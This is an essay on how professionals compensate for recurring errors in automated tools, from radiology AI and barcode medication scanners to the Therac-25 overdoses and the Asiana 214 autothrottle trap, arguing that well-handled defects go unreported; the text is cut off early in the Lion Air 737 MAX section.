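# How Professionals Work Around Recurring AI Errors, and What Oversight Can Learn from Them

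## Workarounds, systematic errors and tolerated defects

People who use an automated tool every day learn where it goes wrong and find ways to compensate. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at a public hospital in Brisbane that installed an AI tool to mark possible abnormalities on CT scans. The tool sometimes marked artifacts, which are patterns that come from the scanning process rather than the patient's body. One consultant said, "But yeah, I can work around it." Another consultant, interviewed before the tool arrived, knew of no way to report problems with new software to anyone.

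People had this kind of knowledge about conventional machines before they had it about AI. Operators of radiation therapy machines had it in the 1980s, and airline pilots have it about cockpit automation. Child welfare screeners, doctors and programmers now have it about software that predicts or generates. These users are among the best sources for an outsider who wants to know how a tool fails, but little of what they know reaches anyone else. A user who compensates well for a dangerous defect can also keep it from being noticed.

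### Errors that a user can learn

A tool that searches for something can report something that isn't there (a false positive) or miss something that is (a false negative). Staff in Britain's National Health Service describe both errors in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), a study of software that prioritises chest X-rays. One radiologist found that in young people the software sometimes "overcalled" the hilar region, where the airways and large blood vessels enter the lungs. Another interviewee had found several cancers that the software had missed.

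The false alarms took up time, since the radiologist got a colleague to look at those films. But users see every false alarm, because the tool marks it on the screen. A miss leaves no mark, so they discover it only by reading the film independently or by hearing later that the patient was ill. Users therefore probably know a good deal more about their tools' false alarms than about their misses.

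Systematic errors, unlike random ones, recur under recognisable conditions. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The software works well on patients in general but less well on neurosurgical patients with implanted devices such as shunts and pressure probes, mainly because metal disturbs the image.

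Experience with a tool helps a doctor find its errors only if those errors follow a pattern. Suppose a tool misreads 50 scans in every 1,000, and a doctor has time to recheck 100. If the errors are random, rechecking any 100 scans will catch about five of them. Knowing the error rate helps the doctor judge how far to trust the tool overall, but not which scans to check. If 40 of the 50 errors instead fall among 100 scans that show metal, a doctor who knows this can recheck those scans and catch 40 errors.

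To work around an error that follows a pattern, users have to be able to see the condition that triggers it before they know the right answer, and they have to find out reasonably often that the tool was wrong. Metal in the head is easy to see. A programming fault that corrupts a result only when two values happen to coincide is also systematic, but it may seem random to the user.

A tool's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A user who knows the boundary can override the tool, or decide not to follow its output, in cases where it tends to fail. The brain-bleed software, roughly, is less trustworthy when there is metal in the head. Other boundaries are much harder to put into words, and laboratory experiments have tested how well people learn them.

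Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the research, lists it as one way a wrong suggestion can get past a clinician. The review also notes that non-specialists and resident doctors may benefit from AI assistance but may also be more prone to accept it uncritically. If that's right, the people who rely on a tool most may know least about where it fails.

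### Workarounds in organisations

Researchers usually trace work on workarounds to the computer scientist Les Gasser, who studied in the 1980s how people fit computing into routine work. *A chronology of definitions*, a textbook chapter on workarounds, describes the three responses Gasser saw when computing fell short of what a task needed. People adjusted the work and the computing to each other (which Gasser called "fitting"), did extra work to make up the shortfall ("augmenting"), or worked around the system by using it in a way its designers had not intended or avoiding it altogether.

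*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) retells an example from Gasser in which engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. They therefore entered the temperature coefficients as though the pipes were meant to run cold. This workaround required knowing when the program erred and which false input would produce a better output. A new employee who entered the correct coefficients would have got the wrong answer.

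Alter's own definition covers almost any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that gets people past an obstacle, including changes that serve only the person making them. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have used the word inconsistently enough to cast doubt on some of their conclusions. A narrower definition is more useful for tools that err: a workaround is an action outside the official procedure that lets a user get the job done despite a tool's defect. Workaround knowledge is what users know about when the tool errs, how to spot the errors and how to compensate for them. Most of it is unwritten, but Alter describes IT service desks that follow standard guidelines and keep a "Known Error Database" of problems and their workarounds.

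Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, counted the ways nurses work around a safety system that involves no AI. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the packet and the patient's wristband, and the system checks the patient, drug, dose, route and time against the order. Between 2003 and 2006 the researchers watched nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, sat in on meetings and took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail. They also examined a month of logs from four hospitals, covering 307,698 drug administrations. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted and for 4.2% of the patients.

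The causes were mundane and included smudged labels, chewed or soaked wristbands, failing batteries and patchy wireless. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40-milligram one. Some remedies were alarming. Staff stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes to doorjambs, carts and their own belt rings, and scanned those instead. The patient still gets the medicine, but the scan no longer confirms that it is the right patient, because the copied barcode matches the order regardless of who is in the bed.

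Copied wristbands also make the log less reliable. The software records each override and requires a reason, but a scan of a copied wristband looks like a properly verified dose. The 10.3% override rate therefore leaves out some of the worst workarounds, which could be seen only by observers on the ward. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that any one of their methods would have found only a subset of the workarounds.

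Despite these problems, there is evidence that the scanners reduce medication errors. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), an advisory from Pennsylvania's patient safety authority, cites studies in which scanners cut these errors by 65% to 86%, though Koppel and colleagues thought the benefit at the bedside had not yet been clearly demonstrated. The advisory also describes errors that hospitals reported to the state, which occurred after staff worked around the scanners or overrode their alerts. The causes of the workarounds have changed little. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, still lists missing or unusable barcodes and a poor fit with clinical work. Such a review can't show how common these problems are, but nurses have been working around them for about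 twenty years.

### Why a good fix hides the defect

Tucker and Edmondson (2003) offer an explanation for this persistence in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of which they had picked for their reputation for excellent nursing. Of the 194 failures they recorded, 28 were errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or needlessly. The other 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing or something was in the way.

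First-order problem solving means fixing the immediate problem so that work can continue. For example, a night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit. Second-order problem solving means also acting on the cause. Tucker and Edmondson used a very lenient standard for this, counting any response that drew somebody's attention to what had happened. Even so, nurses dealt with 93% of the problems by first-order problem solving alone, and only 7% of their responses counted as second-order. When one nurse did telephone another unit about a colleague's mistake, she began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

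The nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten of those whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame three qualities that hospitals normally count as virtues: nurses who take personal responsibility, units that run with no slack, and managers who let staff work independently. Most of the nurses they interviewed felt gratified when they got past an obstacle, and 70% believed that their manager expected them to cope alone.

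A third of the observation hours came from the intensive care unit of one small hospital, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. The failures were also mostly missing supplies and information rather than wrong answers from a machine. A nurse notices when linen is missing, but a doctor who has accepted a wrong output does not know there is a problem, so the finding applies best to errors that users have already learned to spot.

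When the tool makes one of those errors, the user notices and corrects it, so the finished work is fine. A manager or manufacturer who looks only at the finished work sees no problem and has no reason to fix the tool, so the error recurs. By then the user is quicker at correcting it and has even less reason to complain.

Accident counts can be a misleading measure of a tool's safety. Suppose a tool makes the same dangerous error 1,000 times a year and its users catch it 99% of the time, so that it gets through ten times. If the users improve to 99.9%, it gets through only once, and anyone counting accidents will conclude that the tool has become ten times safer, though the tool has not changed. If newcomers who catch the error 80% of the time replace those users, it gets through 200 times. The errors that users catch are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and they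 provide nearly all the information about the defect.

*Why digital health fails silently* (2026) similarly argues that incident reports about hospital software often capture the moment when a workaround stops working. Such reports are therefore a poor sample of a tool's defects, because they leave out the ones that users handle well. Staff may also keep errors out of the reports in other ways. A study included in the review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013) describes nurses who got around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as one.

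### Normalization of deviance

The best-known case in this literature suggests that getting the knowledge to the people in charge may not be enough. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for some nine years, according to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), and arrived at the idea of the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to treat a known departure from safe performance as acceptable because nothing bad has followed yet.

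Vaughan describes a cycle. Engineers found O-ring damage they had not expected from the design and officially recognised it as a possible danger. They studied it and tried a remedy, such as the heat-resistant putty mentioned in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. They then formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew and returned. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had accepted the last time. Each step was small, and nobody noticed how far the standard had moved since the late 1970s.

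In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how the evidence made the drift easy. The signals were mixed at first. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed so unusual that a repeat looked unlikely. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a reassuring sign that the machine was operating as predicted. NASA did halt flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it kept to its schedule when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it.

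Vaughan says that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and people generally followed the rules and took comfort from having done so. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' analysis, and the engineers concluded that it was safe to fly. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam broke off during launch. In both cases the information reached senior managers, but by then it no longer looked like a warning.

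Several writers have recently applied the idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) connects an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison worried that nobody would care until an attack caused a headline-grabbing loss. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues more broadly that deviance has now become normal in AI development as a whole, and stresses that this can happen without anyone intending harm.

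The analogy is plausible, but years without a disaster look the same whether people are drifting towards danger or were safe all along. NASA could have told the two apart from the damage on the boosters it recovered. For an AI tool, the closest equivalent is a record of the errors its users caught.

### The case for adaptation

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher and one of the founders of resilience engineering, sees workarounds as a normal part of work, not as the symptoms described so far. He argues that no procedure can foresee every condition of real work, so people constantly adjust what they do, and nearly always it goes well. When it goes badly, investigators blame the adjustment without noticing that people made the same one when things went well. Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, the job as the rule-writers picture it, from work-as-done. In his view, local adaptation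 keeps imperfect systems safe. For example, if a ward followed the barcode protocol exactly, a patient with a chewed wristband would have to wait for medicine.

*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* (2026) turns this into a procedure for investigators. Before blaming a deviation, they should find out how common it is in ordinary work, for instance by checking trends in electronic records. If half the nurses on a ward scan a barcode on the doorjamb, the practice is not one nurse's lapse.

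That seems right about blame, but it doesn't settle whether scanning the doorjamb is safe, and a long record of uneventful repetition is what reassured NASA. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (2026) presents some middle ground from the work of René Amalberti, another safety researcher. In this account, minor deviations occur in every safety-critical system, and managers often see them as useful. Under sustained pressure, a deviation that began as a sensible adaptation can become entrenched and grow into a hazard over the years, while relieving the pressure may bring good practice back.

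Hollnagel's argument is a strong reason not to ban workarounds, since somebody has to compensate for the defect as long as it exists. But it does not justify leaving the defect unfixed or not telling its maker about it.

Whether a workaround protected people or only postponed the harm depends partly on whether one operator or a whole profession knew about the defect, and whether anyone wrote it down in a form that another user could apply. It also depends on whether somebody able to fix the tool heard about the defect, whether that person took it as a warning or as normal behavior, and what happened when the workaround failed because the user was new, tired or had never met that kind of case.

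## Radiation therapy operators and the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, based on lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

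The Therac-25 did not use AI. A single programmer wrote its software over several years, in assembly language for a 1970s minicomputer. Its faults were systematic, but at least one depended on timing, so it looked random to everybody for weeks.

The Therac-25 treated tumors near the surface with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. It treated deeper tumors with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam but absorbed much of it, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The great danger was that the machine would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, and nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

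An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that can block the beam regardless of what the software does. AECL left many of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

### Codes that usually meant nothing

When the software detected a fault, it stopped the treatment in one of two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", used for supposedly minor faults, the operator could press P, for "proceed", to continue with the same settings. This worked up to five times before the machine suspended itself.

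Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use the messages only during development.

Operators often saw malfunction messages. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine account of the accidents, reports up to four error messages a day at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, so the rate may have varied a good deal. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She remembered from her training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that she believed an overdose was virtually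 impossible.

Pressing P was first-order problem solving, but not strictly a workaround, because the manufacturer had provided the option and operators used it as standard procedure. It was a reasonable habit, given what operators knew. If a clinic had ten pauses a day, its operators would have pressed P 2,500 times over 250 working days, perhaps without a single injury. As in the normalization of deviance at NASA, each uneventful stop made the next one easier to dismiss.

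In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to try again, four times in all, until the machine suspended itself. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

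That November, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P to continue. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

### Two overdoses in Tyler, Texas

On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumor from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads of electrons. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and hit the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready, so she turned the beam on.

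The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet on the side of the machine called this a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed P to proceed. The same thing happened again.

When the beam first came on, the patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when it came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimeter across, and he died five months after the accident.

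The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of tasks that run at once. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's own description. Somewhat simplified, it worked like this:

1. When the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, the software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One part of the program looked up the beam settings for the mode on the screen, in this case X-ray, and began setting the bending magnets. This took about eight seconds.
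3. The program should have kept checking for edits while it set the magnets. A coding mistake turned off the check after the first of several short delays, so it missed any edit after that.
4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did pick up the corrected mode and used it to position the turntable for electrons.
5. If the operator made the correction and got back to the bottom line within the eight seconds, the first part of the program never detected the change, and the treatment went ahead.

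The beam therefore had its X-ray settings while the turntable was in the electron position, but the screen showed the correct prescription. The beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, and they gave a low reading. On the screen, a lethal overdose looked like an underdose, one of the machine's most familiar and harmless faults.

The center shut the machine down the next day. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing it and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL's staff suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the center put the machine back into service on April 7.

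Four days later the same operator was preparing to treat a man with skin cancer on his face. She made the same slip, corrected it in the same way and got the same message. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and ran into the room, where the patient was moaning for help. He died on May 1.

The operator did not press P that day, and a single dose killed the patient. Habituation to the codes therefore explains only part of the harm. It led operators to expose the first Tyler patient to the beam a second time, and the Hamilton patient probably several more times, but the first overdose came before any message appeared. Leveson and Turner call the user interface a side issue in the accidents, and put more blame on poor software engineering and on a design that depended on software for safety. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), written thirty years after the accidents, argues that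 it isn't realistic to rely on operators to catch errors, particularly without giving them the means to do so.

Habituation probably did more damage by delaying the diagnosis of the machine's fault. The machine stopped so often that one more unexplained stop was weak evidence of a serious problem. After the first Tyler accident, the hospital physicist found the machine's calibration normal, and the staff kept treating patients with it for the rest of the day.

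### Reproducing Malfunction 54

After the second accident, the physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service and called AECL. He then began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. According to Rose, the two of them stayed at the console that Friday after everyone else had gone home, typing the prescription and changing "x" to "e" for hours until the message appeared.

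The fault depended on editing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to produce it at will. He first measured a dose of about 804 rads, then realised that his ion chamber was saturated. After adjusting the measurement, he found that the dose was above 4,000 rads. The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error, and Hager explained that the engineer had to type quickly. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

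The fault occurred only if the operator typed "x" by mistake and corrected it within eight seconds. Her experience led her to do both, because she was used to typing "x" and worked quickly. An engineer testing the machine carefully has no reason to make that mistake or to hurry.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

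More testing of the same kind might not have helped. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that both software faults identified in the accidents appeared only when an operator acted within a very narrow window of time, and he thought testing was unlikely to find all such errors. Leveson also thought standard testing would most likely have missed the known faults, and noted that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first overdose.

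The operator knew which keys she had pressed, but there is no sign that she knew her speed mattered. In a report, she would probably have written that she corrected the mode and turned on the beam. An engineer who followed that description at an ordinary pace would have seen the machine work normally. Experienced users may not think to mention parts of how they work that would help an investigation, so an investigator has to watch them or learn to copy them.

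Hager wrote the procedure down, going through the data entry key by key, and Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator* reproduces his statement. He tells the reader to advance "rapidly" to the bottom of the display and "immediately" go back up, but gives no time limit for the edit. Someone who had never met the operator could use these instructions to test another machine.

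Students could trigger the bug too. The University of Chicago taught students on a Therac-20, which shared some of the Therac-25's code. Ever since the university acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. After hearing about Tyler, Frank Borger, the university's physicist, found by experimenting that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's hardware stopped the beam from turning on, so no patient was at risk.

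The blown fuses were near misses with an obvious pattern, but nobody connected them to a dangerous fault until Borger heard the news from Tyler and knew what to look for. They also suggest that real use exposed the bug because it was varied. Practised operators triggered it by working fast and beginners by working in unusual ways, and AECL's testing had apparently covered neither.

### What the users and the regulator did

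On April 15, 1986, AECL wrote to its customers telling them to stop using the up-arrow key, remove its cap and fix the switch open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard, or explain why the key should be disabled. A clinic given this workaround without knowing that the key could lead to a fatal overdose had little reason to put up with the inconvenience, or to look for other ways the fault could be triggered.

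On May 2 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a new notice and a plan to correct the defect. The agency had first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. The rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries.

Physicists elsewhere had already come across parts of the problem. In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, suspected that a patient had a radiation burn and asked AECL whether the electron beam could come on without the magnets spreading it. AECL told him this was impossible. In January 1986 staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient with a striped burn. AECL replied that its machine could not have caused the injury and that apparently no similar injuries had occurred. The staff had even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

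The users formed a group, which first met in August 1986 and complained about how little they had been told. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumors. Several users described safety hardware they had added to their own machines. AECL called one of these devices, an interlock in Vancouver, redundant, but the users disagreed.

In January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed a second patient because of a different bug. A software counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it was at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable's position. The operator pressed P after the first pause. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. An AECL manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but the company had not yet installed them.

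In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The advice stood until August. In March the users, the manufacturer and the regulators met, reviewed all six accidents and listed changes in order of priority. A Canadian official said they reached a consensus in one day.

The final plan, in July, had more than 20 changes and included three pieces of hardware that users had requested. A new circuit would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Dose malfunctions would suspend treatment, which the Canadian regulator had asked for before either of the Tyler accidents. Operators would also get messages they could understand.

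Leveson and Turner conclude that it was users who found the problems and forced AECL to respond, and that users can do this only if they have the information they need. At the March meeting, users had asked for the source code and a printed record of the machine's actions to help diagnose faults. AECL refused to release the code and said the computer had too little memory for the record. At Tyler, Hager had been able to work from the operator's memory of what she typed.

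## Airline pilots, the Boeing 777 autothrottle and the 737 MAX

The clinics that used the Therac-25 had poor manuals, and no rule required them to report injuries. Airline pilots have thick manuals, regular simulator training and a maintenance log in which the captain must record defects after each flight. Yet a Boeing 777 crashed in San Francisco in 2013 and a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Java in 2018. Before each crash, other pilots had run into the same problem without crashing.

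The automation on both aircraft followed fixed rules and was not AI. Both systems did what their designers had programmed them to do, though on the 737 MAX a faulty sensor gave the system false data.

### How the 777's autothrottle stopped controlling speed

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

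The pilot flying was a captain with more than 10,000 hours of experience, but he was still learning the 777. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had flown it for 33.5 hours with instructors and had followed a radio beam down to the runway on every approach. This was his first attempt outside a simulator to land it by sight, without an electronic guide to the correct descent path. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

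An airliner's autopilot can raise or lower the nose, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. Either can control the speed, depending on the mode the pilot selects. In "flight level change" mode (FLCH), which takes the aircraft to a chosen altitude, the autopilot controls the speed by adjusting the nose, while the autothrottle just supplies power for a climb or cuts it for a descent.

The crew lost automatic speed control in five steps:

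1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. The pilot selected FLCH to get down faster.
2. The altitude set on the control panel was higher than the aircraft, so the automation began to climb towards it.
3. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Because he had overridden the autothrottle by hand, it switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers alone and does not control the speed.
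5. He lowered the nose to descend. The autopilot was off and the autothrottle was in HOLD, so only the pilots could now keep the speed up.

The word HOLD appeared on the pilots' displays, but none of the three noticed it. At 500 feet the speed had dropped to 137 knots, the correct landing speed, but it kept dropping because the engines were still idling. The instructor called out "speed" and added full power at about 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots, too slow to climb away.

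Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's handling of the flight for the NTSB, writes that all three pilots believed the autothrottle should have come on and kept the approach speed. The 777 has a low-speed protection, which pilots call "wake-up", that turns on a disengaged autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow. It doesn't work in HOLD, because the autothrottle is already engaged in that mode. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports Cox's estimate that the protection, if it had worked in HOLD, would probably have added power 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the crash.

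Pilots came to call this the "FLCH trap". The same sequence of actions produces HOLD every time, but a pilot who doesn't know the sequence will see an autothrottle that nearly always controls the speed and occasionally, for no apparent reason, does not.

### The flight director switches

Asiana's pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches that would have restored the autothrottle's speed control. They turned off both pilots' flight directors, the guide lines on each display that show where to point the nose, and then turned the supervising pilot's back on. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by NTSB investigators, explains that the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed when the autopilot and both flight directors are off.

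On Flight 214 the pilot called for "flight director off", and the crew did a version of this. They ended up with the right setting, the pilot's flight director off and the instructor's on. But the two switches were never off at the same time, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. The NTSB found that if both had been off even briefly, the autothrottle would have changed modes and maintained 137 knots.

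Boeing's operations manual and training manual for 777 crews did not mention the practice. The NTSB's final report ties it to visual approaches, while its slides say that pilots did not use it on those but did on circling approaches, in which they line up with one runway and then maneuver to land on another. Perhaps pilots did not agree on when to do it.

They also may not have thought of the practice as a fix for the autothrottle. The NTSB points out that pilots don't need the guide lines on a visual approach and may find them distracting, which is reason enough to switch them off. A pilot who had learned the practice as a way to clear the display would care which switches ended up on and off. He would have no reason to care whether both had been off at the same time, although only that affected the speed.

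### Who already knew about the trap

NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said that one Asiana instructor knew of at least three occasions on which the 777's autothrottle logic had confused other pilots. The instructor apparently did nothing to get the airline's training changed, according to *Asiana 214*, the aviation magazine AIN's report on the board's June 2014 meeting. The ground instructor who had taught the supervising captain called the autothrottle's change to HOLD mode an anomaly. Sumwalt objected that Boeing had designed the aircraft to operate that way.

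Calling the autothrottle's behavior an anomaly will probably make pilots think of a rare glitch that they can't foresee. If they hear instead that the autothrottle never protects them in HOLD, they can look for HOLD on the display.

There were probably more cases elsewhere. In *NTSB update on Asiana 214*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, an anonymous contributor wrote that crews at their airline had made the same mistake several times and caught it early. Nobody can check this account, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Sumwalt heard from the Asiana instructor.

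Regulators had also encountered the problem. Boeing's 787 has a similar autothrottle, and Eugene Arnold, a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was surprised during a test flight when it did not engage automatically in some modes. He had to add power himself. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Arnold considered this "a less-than-desirable feature" that Boeing could improve. In 2011 the European Aviation Safety Agency called the missing protection an "inconsistency" and suggested a change to avoid confusing pilots.

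Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manual but kept the design, arguing that the FAA had certified the autothrottle and that it had caused no problems in service. The second reason is weak, because crews who noticed the trap in time would push the levers forward and land normally. Pilots in the United States can report such near misses through a confidential scheme, but a crew that blamed its own inattention might see no problem with the aircraft to report. One instructor at one airline knew of at least three such episodes. If Boeing never heard about them, its claim of no problems in service was little more than a claim that there had been no crashes.

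When investigators asked whether crews knew about the autothrottle's missing wake-up, the head of training at a large 777 operator replied, "I don't think it was widely known at all," according to FlightGlobal. Boeing knew, as did a few instructors and test pilots, but most of the people flying the aircraft apparently did not.

### Pilot error and the design of the autothrottle

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the probable cause entirely to the crew's conduct. They mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, failed to monitor the airspeed and waited too long to abandon the landing. The report lists the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description by Boeing and Asiana as contributing factors, along with fatigue, the crew's poor communication, the pilot's training and the instructor's supervision.

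There is good evidence for ranking the crew's errors first among the causes of the crash. At 500 feet the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when it needed about 700. Under Asiana's rules, either fact should have led the crew to abandon the approach. The airspeed was displayed throughout. The pilots realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. They could have noticed and acted on all of this without knowing about the autothrottle's HOLD mode.

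Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault, but AIN's *Closing in* (2014) reports that the airline also blamed an inadequate low-speed warning and inconsistent autothrottle logic. According to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*, Boeing strongly rejected the finding that the system's complexity had contributed. The 777 had been in service since 1995 without a fatal accident, which Boeing could reasonably take as a sign that trained crews cope with the autothrottle. But that record leaves out crews who caught their mistakes in time. The NTSB's finding convincingly explains this crash, but it is little guide to how dangerous the autothrottle's design was.

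Asiana's automation policy may also have made its pilots worse at noticing falling speed. The airline wanted them to use automation as much as possible, and crews usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, the pilot would most likely have noticed the speed falling and added power.

In a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the agency to require Boeing to develop better training on the autothrottle's modes, and to require airlines to give that training to 777 pilots. It also asked the FAA to require Boeing to revise its stall protection demonstration to show when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. The board requested a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to produce guidance that would help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. It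 did not ask the FAA to order a change to the 777's autothrottle.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and it is harder to establish how far the FAA carried these out than what they were. One anecdote suggests that knowledge of the FLCH trap spread slowly. A member of the NTSB's board at the time of the investigation wrote for Informa Markets about riding in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777 four years after the crash. He asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD, and he describes the exchange as shocking, given how widely pilots had discussed the trap by then.

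### The Lion Air flight that landed

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operating as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructs both flights in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

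The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing wanted it to feel like the older model so that pilots would not need simulator training. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the wing met the air at a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor for that angle. A pilot could stop MCAS by using the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

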